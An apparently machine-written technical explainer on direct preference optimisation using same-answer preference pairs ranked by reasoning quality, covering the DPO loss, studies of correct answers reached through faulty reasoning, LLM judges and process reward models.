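# Direct preference optimisation with pairs labelled by reasoning quality

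## Preference pairs, reasoning traces and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because it needs no separate reward model and no trial and error. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human judgements, then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

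DPO needs pairs of responses in which one is labelled as better. For problems with a checkable answer, developers have mostly preferred responses with the right answer over those with a wrong one. This rule can't rank two responses that are both right, but a developer can still rank them by scoring the reasoning that led to the answer, and then run DPO on the resulting pairs.

### Two ways to simplify a fraction

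A language model given a maths problem usually writes out some working, called the reasoning trace, before giving its final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count the answer as the last step of the trace, but it is simpler to treat the two separately when both responses in a preference pair have the same answer.

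Suppose the prompt is to simplify 16/64. One response divides the numerator and denominator by 16 and gets 1/4. Another strikes out the 6 in each and also gets 1/4. Both answers are correct, but the second method is invalid. Applied to 12/24, it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Apart from trivial cases such as 20/30, it works for only four fractions below one with two-digit numerators and denominators: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

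The prompt and the two responses become a preference pair once somebody marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. This is a same-answer pair because both responses end in the same correct answer. Most people would choose the response that uses division and reject the one that uses striking-out. The difficulty is getting a computer to make that choice for tens of thousands of problems.

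An outcome label depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it gives both responses a 1 and cannot distinguish them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses two indicators, one for a correct answer and one for a chain of thought that is logically accurate and complete. The division response gets a 1 on both, while the striking-out response gets a 1 for its answer and a 0 for its reasoning. In the training set-up the paper analyses, the reward depends on the answer alone.

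A process score is a number for the reasoning trace, which a scorer can build up from individual steps or assign to the whole trace. If a scorer gives the division 0.95 and the striking-out 0.10, the two responses can be ranked again. Whether the ranking is right depends on the scorer, and a good scorer is expensive. Checking an answer on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, only means comparing two integers. To label the reasoning, Uesato and colleagues had human annotators look for the first major mistake in each solution, which yielded 1,560 usable solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, later collected about 800,000 human labels for single steps across 75,000 solutions to harder problems.

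### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

DPO rests on an older model of how comparisons come about. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 as a way to rank things from contests between two at a time, and it has since served for sports teams and chess players. Applied to responses, it reads:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

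Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are two responses to it, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $a$. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good a response $y$ is. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability that the judge prefers $a$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is about 0.88 when the reward for $a$ is 2 higher than the reward for $b$, and exactly one half when the rewards are equal.

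That last value shows the problem with 16/64 formally. If the reward is just the outcome label, both responses have reward 1, the difference is 0, and the model gives each an equal chance of being preferred.

In RLHF, the second stage of training looks for a language model that earns high reward without straying far from where it started. The starting point, frozen, is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has a known exact solution:

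$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

The best model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. In practice $Z(x)$ is the obstacle, because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward:

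$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains only the language model and its frozen copy. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data:

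$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one ($w$ for winner, $l$ for loser).
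- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole text of a response, reasoning and answer together.
- $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of a response: its log probability under the model in training minus its log probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made that text more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less.
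- $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the trained one back. As Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, puts it, a large $\beta$ keeps the model close and a small one leaves it free to deviate.

The loss falls as the chosen response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. Each training step pushes the log probability of the chosen text up and that of the rejected text down. The push is strongest for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order, and it weakens as the chosen response's log-ratio moves further above the rejected one's.

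The numbers in this example for the fraction are invented, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the log-ratio to +2 for the division and −3 for the striking-out, the difference is 5, which $\beta$ scales to 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same difference and the same loss, even though the division has become *less* probable than it was before training. Lambert warns about this effect, which is called likelihood displacement.

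The DPO formula takes two texts and their order, but not the correctness of an answer or the size of a process score. A pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.10 counts as much as a pair with 0.95 and 0.94, unless the developer discards the second pair beforehand. The model can therefore learn about good reasoning only from the choice of pairs and the order within each pair.

### Outcome-labelled pairs and the problems they leave out

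In preference pairs for reasoning tasks, the preferred solution has usually been the one with the correct final answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. A program labelled each solution a winner if its final answer matched the reference answer and a loser if it did not. The researchers drew ten pairs per problem, trained the model on them, and repeated the procedure with the new model, for four rounds in total. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 81.6%.

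The training loss combined the DPO loss with a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Accuracy after the first round was 73.1% with this term and 61.8% without it. Without the term, the probability of the chosen responses fell during training.

Their abstract describes the method as optimising for winning against losing reasoning steps. This slightly overstates what it does because, as they say themselves, they assume a correctness measure for the final answer and none for the steps. A solution that reached the right answer by striking out the sixes would therefore have been grouped with the winners. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, mainly criticise such methods for this, though their own method still pairs correct responses with incorrect ones and changes only which of those pairs to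 keep.

The recipe also wastes problems. If a model writes $p$ correct and $q$ incorrect solutions, there are $p \times q$ ways to set a right one against a wrong one. When $q$ is 0, there are none. Two correct solutions can be set against each other in $p(p-1)/2$ ways. For eight samples per problem:

| Correct samples out of 8 | Correct-against-incorrect pairs | Same-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
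| 8 | 0 | 28 |
| 7 | 7 | 21 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row becomes more common as models improve. A model that solves a given problem half the time gets all eight independent samples right about one time in 250, while a model that solves it 95% of the time does so about two times in three. Same-answer pairs don't help with the bottom row, where there is no correct answer to share.

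For problems that the model never solved, Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the winners. They had no substitute for a missing loser, so they dropped problems without an incorrect solution. In the last two rounds, they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 0.8 to 1.3 to try to get enough wrong answers.

The same thing happens in *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge from before-and-after screenshots whether an action on a computer interface worked. It samples five responses per input and pairs right verdicts with wrong ones. Its 880 training cases yielded 559 pairs, so at least 321 cases yielded none. Some were lost to disputed labels or malformed responses, and others presumably because the samples were all right or all wrong. The paper concedes that correct verdicts "do not guarantee correct explanations".

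Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how, after the release of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, much of the field moved to training in which an automatic checker gives each response a reward, often just 0 or 1. The best-known such method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to a problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the responses are correct, each reward equals the average and every difference is zero. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) gives the general principle that when all samples receive the same reward, the gradient contains no information about which was better.

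DPO is still used alongside these methods, partly because it needs little compute. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran six rounds of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, using a single 80GB GPU. Their model averaged 48.2 on five mathematics benchmarks, while a comparable model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 48.8.

However, not all developers label their pairs by whether the answer is correct. The open reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025) learned from pairs in which a more capable model wrote the chosen response and a less capable one wrote the rejected response. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs scored by a judge model, which was instructed to score mainly by the helpfulness or safety of the final answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still describe pairing a correct response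 with an incorrect one as the typical method for reasoning tasks.

*CoME* (2026), which trains a mobile agent, has a separate procedure for the top row of the table, where all sampled trajectories are correct. The preferred trajectory in each pair is the one with the best reasoning score, and the rejected one reached the correct result through invalid intermediate steps. This is almost exactly the 16/64 case.

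The maximum is 28 pairs, but the number of useful pairs may be much lower. Suppose that seven of the eight samples divide by 16 and one strikes out the sixes. Then only seven of the 28 pairs compare sound working with unsound. The other 21 compare two correct divisions, and a gap in score between those may reflect clarity, length or noise in the scorer.

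## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

The supply of useful same-answer pairs depends on how often a model reasons badly and still gets the right answer. The example with eight fraction solutions assumed a rate of one in eight. Measured rates range from about 5% to almost 70%, partly because definitions of bad reasoning differ.

### How often it happens

The most careful count is in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Three frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps. The researchers labelled whether each solution's final answer was correct and where its first false step was, if it had one. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer,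 and 24 had a correct answer but at least one false step. Those 24 make up about 16% of the 154 solutions with correct answers.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate twice as high on AIME 2026, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model Nemotron 3 Super wrote 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems. Four other models then read each solution, listed its defects and debated them until a moderator model wrote a joint verdict. Of the 1,920 solutions, 1,536 reached the right answer, and the jury found at least one defect in 505 of those, or 33%. Correct solutions had an average of 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while wrong ones had an average of 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal.

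This gap is some evidence that the jury detects real mistakes, because the jury did not have the answer key. But Wang and colleagues warn against taking the findings at face value, since no human checked them. Two thirds of the correct traces had no defects worth mentioning, and the rest had about three each.

Both counts depend on somebody's reading of ordinary prose. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using synthetic word problems, for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. They trained very small models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. At that difficulty, nearly every correct answer had a valid trace, but on problems of 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers had an invalid one.

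More than half of these invalid traces had the right format and arithmetic, and failed only because some step used the wrong quantity. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the manatees where it should add the glands gets the right total only because the two numbers are equal. The exact rate probably doesn't carry over to other problems, because all the arithmetic here is modulo 23 and always answering zero is right about 15% of the time. The rise with difficulty is more likely to.

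The lowest and highest rates of faulty reasoning behind correct answers both come from automatic scorers. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first error in derivations by four open models, on problems that each model could solve at least some of the time. It found an error behind about 5% of the correct answers from Qwen and Phi-4, 14% of those from Mistral and 16% of those from Llama. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a rate of 50% to 69% for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it counts a trace as flawed whenever an automated score falls below 0.8, so the rate depends on that cut-off. On GSM8K, the same rule marks 44% to 63% of correct solutions as flawed, which looks too high if "flawed" means unsound in the way that striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4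 is unsound.

### What the 24 errors did to the argument

Yeadon and colleagues counted a step as false if it committed to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or earlier reasoning in the trace. They selected the earliest such step, whether or not anything depended on it. They then sorted the 24 errors by the role each played in the solution.

Eight were exploratory, or the model repaired them before the end. In one, the model stated that the Choi rank of a quantum channel was 1, but several steps later it calculated the rank properly, got a different value, and returned to a correct bound.

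In seven cases, the error was in a side claim. For example, one question required only the amplitude of a wave passing through a slab, and the model gave the right amplitude but described the phase incorrectly.

Another seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that did not change the conclusion. In one derivation, the same wrong factor, which could only be plus or minus one, appeared in two places and cancelled.

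Only two errors made the argument invalid. Part of one question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the *amplitude* decreases. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many eigenvalues in a physical model lie below 14. The language model claimed that every non-zero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, so it counted one value near 12 as two. There are actually two separate values, 11.79 and 11.85, but both lie below 14, so the count was right.

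Broken arguments, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, appear in 1.3% of the correct traces, while 16% contain an error of any kind. The difference matters a great deal when building same-answer pairs. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly eight times and errors fall independently. The eight traces will include at least one flawed trace about 74% of the time if any false step counts as a flaw, but only about 10% of the time if the argument must be broken. The true shares are probably lower, because mistakes tend to cluster on particular problems.

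Weaker models may well break the argument more often than these three did. The categories in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) come from reading the outputs of a model with 4 billion parameters, and they look worse:

- **Outcome irrelevance:** the model finds $x=-5$ where it should find $x=5$, but the question asks for $|x|$.
- **Neglected preconditions:** the model applies a transformation without checking that it is allowed, and the answer happens to survive.
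- **Numerical coincidence:** the method is unsound and works only for these numbers, as with 16/64.
- **Miracle steps:** after some confused working, the correct expression appears with no derivation.

The first of these matches the errors that cancelled each other out in the physics traces. The last has no real counterpart there, because Yeadon and colleagues did not count a true statement as an error merely for lacking a justification.

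Most mistakes in a long trace had no effect on the result, both in the physics study and in a larger sample. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps depend on which in 1,260 traces. Among the false steps written by reasoning models, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. These percentages are approximate because an LLM judge decided which steps were false.

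### How well people and judges find the errors

People who know the subject often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators read the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was correct, 86% on whether the trace contained an error, and 43% on which step contained the first error. Counting choices one step apart as agreement raised the last figure to 64%.

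The main study had two independent sets of labels. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 traces, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 annotated all of them through a structured debate. The two sets agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the traces that both covered. Where both labels specified a step, the steps matched 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. This decided the final label for 16 of the 24 correct-but-flawed traces, so someone else might have counted 18 or 30.

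Yeadon and colleagues then gave the traces to eight LLM judges. In one condition, a judge saw only the problem and the trace. In another, it also saw the reference answer, certified as correct, with a warning that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces a judge flags and the share of clean traces it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The certified answer raised the judges' mean score from 0.637 to 0.796.

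Nearly all of the gain in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers, where judges' recall (the share they flagged) rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces with a correct answer and a false step, recall changed by −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to +0.030. The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the certified answer makes judges worse on such traces, but it gives no sign that the answer helps. A rule that only compares final answers would have scored 0.888 on this dataset, better than the average judge, but would have flagged none of these 24 traces.

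| Part played by the error | Traces | Recall without the answer | Recall with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory or repaired | 8 | 0.453 | 0.359 |
| Side claim | 7 | 0.446 | 0.375 |
| Conclusion untouched | 7 | 0.571 | 0.554 |
| Argument broken | 2 | 0.875 | 0.562 |

The bottom row is weak evidence that judges are best at seeing the errors that matter most, because it contains only two traces.

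For pairs in which both traces reach the same answer, the relevant test of a judge covers only traces with correct answers. On the 154 correct traces, mean balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it. Without it, the average judge flagged about 52% of the flawed traces and 35% of the clean ones. If such a judge read one flawed trace and one clean trace, and its two verdicts were independent, it would rank the clean trace higher 34% of the time, rank the flawed trace higher 17% of the time, and otherwise give both the same verdict. With the reference answer, it would rank the clean trace higher 33% of the time and the flawed trace higher 14% of the time.

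Performance varied widely between the judges behind these averages. On all 237 traces, without the reference answer, Fable 5 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.844 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.795, while DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged almost everything and scored 0.525. A developer can also combine several readings. On a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions with human labels, Wang and colleagues found that a single copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b caught 52% to 55% of the faulty steps, while three copies that deliberated caught 79%. That benchmark was not limited to solutions with correct answers, so the gain on same-answer pairs could be smaller.

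### Swapping the reference answer

The comparison between wrong-answer and correct-answer traces is weak because the traces may differ in ways other than whether the answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with seven of the eight judges in which they kept the trace the same and changed only the certified answer.

Judges assessed 82 traces that ended in a wrong answer, after being told that this answer was the known correct one. The share of traces they flagged was 0.659 lower than when they had the true reference answer, and 0.389 lower than when they had no reference answer. In 177 cases, a judge without a reference answer had identified the first error exactly. When told that the wrong answer was correct, judges passed the trace in 98 of those cases, compared with two when they were given the true answer.

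Certifying a wrong answer as correct also made the judge flag sound reasoning. For 50 clean traces with correct answers, the researchers certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and the flag rate rose by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge placed the supposed error in a step before the conclusion, where none was labelled. Strong judges were no less susceptible to false certification. On the traces with wrong answers, Fable 5's flag rate fell from 0.833 without an answer to 0.192 with the false one.

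When both responses in a pair match the reference answer, showing that answer to a judge doesn't help it tell which response is better, and may lead it to approve both. The sensible default is to leave the reference answer out of the prompt. Any judge should also be tested only on responses with correct final answers before its labels are trusted, because a high score on a set that includes wrong answers may come mostly from comparing answers.

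Two arguments favour showing judges the reference answer anyway. With the answer shown, the share of clean traces that judges pass rises from 0.655 to 0.757. The answer may also help a judge that cannot solve the problem, since *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) questions whether a model unable to tell if an answer is right can assess the reasoning behind it. Neither argument is strong for same-answer pairs, because the reference answer barely changed how well judges separated flawed from clean traces among those with correct answers.

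Wrong answer keys are common enough to make the false certificates realistic. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that they judged incorrect or unphysical. When a pair is built using such a key, both responses share the same wrong answer, and a judge who sees the key is in the same position as the judges in the first half of the experiment.

### Which faults should count

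A developer who builds same-answer pairs has to decide which faults should rank one trace below the other. The published rules differ, partly because they were written for different purposes.

The physics labels count a slip as an error even if the trace later corrects it. This makes sense for testing whether a judge can find false statements, but is less suitable for choosing what a model should imitate. The rejected trace contains both the slip and the correction, and training lowers the probability of both. Corrections are worth keeping because they tend to improve the reasoning. In the traces that Lee and colleagues mapped, 64% of the original steps were right before an explicit correction, and 84% of the replacements were right after it. A trace that reaches the answer without the slip is still shorter and easier to follow, which is a weak reason to prefer it. A developer who worries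 about discouraging self-correction can drop the pair.

A false assumption is a legitimate part of a proof by contradiction, but a scorer that judges each step separately could easily mistake it for an error.

A false aside in a reasoning trace matters even when the answer doesn't depend on it, because a model trained on the trace learns the aside too. On the severity scale that Wang and colleagues gave their jury, a defect is fatal if it would teach a false rule or fact that carries over to other problems, and only major if it is a significant but local mistake. By that standard, a wrong statement about how waves behave in a slab could be worse than an arithmetic slip in the main derivation. This seems the right way to rank defects when building training pairs. A trace that makes a false general claim should not be the preferred one if the other trace makes none, even when the answer didn't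 need the claim.

The rules differ most on steps that are true but unproved. The physics annotators let such steps pass. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) marks a solution as flawed if any step is unsupported, and lists skipped steps among the flaws. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a trace correctly concludes that a matching is unique, but rules out only swaps of two elements and omits longer cycles. The jury rated this gap as major.

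Whether an omission counts as a fault should depend on the task. A proof that omits a case leaves out work the problem asked for. Every trace of a calculation leaves something out, so a rule against all omissions would mainly reward length. LLM judges are also unreliable at enforcing such a rule. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a derivation that left out a rule it needed. A formal verifier rejected it, but the LLM judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. Fluent wording can also lead judges to accept faulty steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly accepted a step that researchers had altered, the step was more likely than usual to contain procedural words such as "let", "substitute" or "cancel".

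A lucky guess should lose to any trace that derives the answer. So should the violin argument and methods that work only for the numbers at hand, since they will fail on the next problem. But a scorer that counts false steps can get this wrong, because a guess need not contain a false statement. If one trace has some aimless working and then states the correct $x=1003$ with no false step, and another derives the answer in full but makes and corrects one slip, the scorer would rank the guess higher.

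## What a process score measures

A process score can be a count of the false steps in a reasoning trace, an estimate of the chance that the trace will end in the right answer, a rating on qualities such as clarity, a figure computed from the model's own probabilities, or the length of the trace. These measures tend to agree when a mistake leads to a wrong answer, but they often disagree on pairs where both traces reach the same answer.

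A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a trace. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term for a model that predicts whether each step is correct, but notes that other papers use it for one that predicts whether the trace will eventually reach the right answer.

### The chance of reaching the right answer

Human labels for steps are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a calculation. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after the step and had a language model, the completer, write the rest several times. Each of these continuations is a rollout. If $k$ out of $N$ rollouts reach the correct answer, the step can get a soft or a hard label:

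$$\text{soft label} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

With eight rollouts per step, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They trained PRMs on the hard labels and used them to choose among 256 solutions to each test problem. On GSM8K, with solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the chosen solution had the right answer 93.2% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a reward model trained on outcome labels and 88.0% for a majority vote.

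The researchers also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the automatic labels. With four rollouts, the hard label was right for 86% of the steps. More rollouts made it less accurate, probably because they give the completer more chances to recover from a bad step. If it recovers one time in five, a bad step is labelled good 59% of the time with four rollouts and 83% with eight.

One example in the paper shows the method working and perhaps also failing. The problem describes an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The sum of the first six terms is $108 + 15d$, where $d$ is the common difference. One solution gives it as $90 + 15d$ and ends with a wrong answer. The PRM scores that step at 0.53 and two later steps at 0.38. The solution the PRM ranks higher ends correctly, with $d=-3$ and a thirteenth term of −18. But as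 printed, it gives the sum as $108 + 30d$, and the PRM scores this step at 0.85. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the definition still requires a high score, because the error didn't make the final answer wrong.

The same thing happens with 16/64. Striking out the sixes leaves 1/4, and nearly every rollout from there will give 1/4 as the answer. The step gets a soft label close to 1 and a hard label of 1, as does dividing the numerator and denominator by 16. If one of eight rollouts after the division goes wrong and none after the false cancellation does, the cancellation gets the higher soft label. These labels accurately estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, but that chance doesn't depend on whether the method was sound.

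Changes in the score have the same problem. One method in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies a step by how much the score changes from the end of the previous step to the end of this one. Striking out the sixes makes the right answer nearly certain, so it raises the score about as much as the division does.

Removing noisy labels doesn't solve this either. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that the least reliable positive labels belong to steps from which only a few rollouts succeed. Dropping those steps would remove some lucky recoveries, but it would keep the cancellation, because all eight rollouts from it succeed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the same hard and soft labels and describes PRMs trained on them as evaluating the *validity* of steps, although the labels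 don't measure validity.

### Whether each step is valid

Before rollouts became common, people judged the steps. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a reference solution and asked them to find the first major mistake in each model solution. They defined a major mistake as a step that expresses incorrect information, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it counted as incorrect, which produced 9,856 step labels. A PRM trained on these labels estimates the probability that all the steps so far are correct.

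The second half of this definition misses the cancellation in 16/64, because the cancellation leads to the correct solution. The first half catches it only if the annotator treats the implied rule as part of the information, since the equation 16/64 = 1/4 is true and only the inference to it is wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers this case explicitly. Its annotators looked for invalid deductions as well as wrong calculations, misapplied concepts and missing justifications. By these criteria, the division is valid and the cancellation isn't, which is the distinction needed to label a pair of solutions with the same answer.

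Reasoning can be marked invalid for faults that differ greatly in seriousness. Uesato and colleagues count one trace as incorrect because it says that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day", even though its arithmetic and answer are right. A model that learns from this trace would pick up bad English but would not learn a wrong method.

Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark steps as good, neutral or bad. Their best process reward model (PRM) helped solve 78% of the problems in a sample from MATH. Labels of this kind usually stop at the first error, because it is unclear whether to call later steps correct if they build on a mistake. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a trace that calculates $x=2$ when it should be $x=3$. Later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong value.

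ProcessBench follows the same convention. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, and a scorer must find the first faulty step in each or report that there is none. Three experts had to agree on each label, and up to two more joined if they didn't. Many solutions still had no agreed label, and the researchers discarded about 30% overall. The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy on the faulty solutions and its accuracy on the clean ones, so a scorer that reports no faults in any solution gets 0.

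Of the solutions with correct answers, 3.5% had a faulty step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two contain mostly olympiad-level problems. The highest rate is far above the 16% that Yeadon and colleagues found for frontier models on physics questions. These math solutions came from older and weaker models, and the annotators also counted missing justifications as errors.

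### Whether rollout labels can teach validity

Rollouts could still be useful despite the tie on 16/64, because a PRM learns from many problems at once. Striking out digits usually leads to a wrong answer, as it does in 12/24, so rollouts that continue from that step mostly fail. A PRM trained on enough such cases might learn to score the step low everywhere, even in the few problems where it works.

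Uesato and colleagues trained two reward models on GSM8K, one on human step labels and the other on outcome labels alone. The outcome-trained model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. This is some evidence that a model can learn to judge steps from outcome labels alone. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer.

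Another experiment came close to a direct test on same-answer responses. For each problem, a model wrote 96 solutions. The baseline method took the most common final answer and picked a solution with that answer at random. The other methods used a reward model to weight the vote, then picked the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. On problems where the final answer was correct, 11.4% of the randomly picked solutions contained a mistake, compared with 3.5% of those picked using the process reward model and 4.4% of those picked using the outcome-trained model.

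These figures are noisy. The baseline rate is 4.8% if both raters must find a mistake and 18.0% if one is enough, while the ranges for the two reward models are 0.5–6.5% and 0.6–8.3%. Some of the difference may also come from the methods getting different problems right. Still, this is good evidence that a score can separate sound from unsound traces with the same answer, even when it is trained without step-level labels. Uesato and colleagues warned that the result might be specific to maths problems like these, where false steps rarely lead to right answers.

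In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models (PRMs) on three kinds of step label and also tested them on harder problems. For the rollout labels, they ran eight completions per step. For the judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each step of the same solutions. The human labels came from Lightman and colleagues. The table gives each PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench and its best-of-8 accuracy, which is how often the solution it picks out of eight has the right answer.

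| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two measures rank the labels in opposite orders. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and a simple majority vote beat all three process reward models (PRMs) with 66.2%. Best-of-8 accuracy depends only on the final answer, so accepting a faulty trace that ends correctly does not lower a PRM's score, but rejecting one can.

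On GSM8K alone, the rollout labels gave the best F1, 74.0 compared with 68.2 for human labels, which fits the earlier finding. On Omni-MATH they gave 19.8 compared with 44.3. Rollout labels seem to teach validity only on problems where a false step nearly always leads to a wrong answer. Unfortunately, harder problems produce the most flawed traces with correct answers.

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a correct answer and a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues measured how often process reward models (PRMs) found the faulty step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels found it in 3.8% of cases, and one trained on human labels in 38.2%. Seven PRMs from other developers ranged from 9.7% to 27.8%. Their own two PRMs reached 53.9% with 7 billion parameters and 58.1% with 72 billion. These percentages are averages that give GSM8K the same weight as the other sets, although it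 supplies only 7 of the 521 cases. If every case counts equally, the figures become 3.6% for the Math-Shepherd PRM, 33.4% for the human-label PRM, and 55.7% and 65.6% for the researchers' smaller and larger PRMs.

The two best PRMs learned from filtered rollout labels. The researchers kept a solution only if an LLM judge and the rollouts agreed on where its first error was. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, about 40% passed the filter, and a PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge labels. The filter would remove the 16/64 cancellation, because the judge should mark an error there and the rollouts wouldn't. The PRM has to learn from cases like 12/24, where both mark one. Its success on the 521 cases suggests that this kind of learning across problems works when the labels are clean enough.

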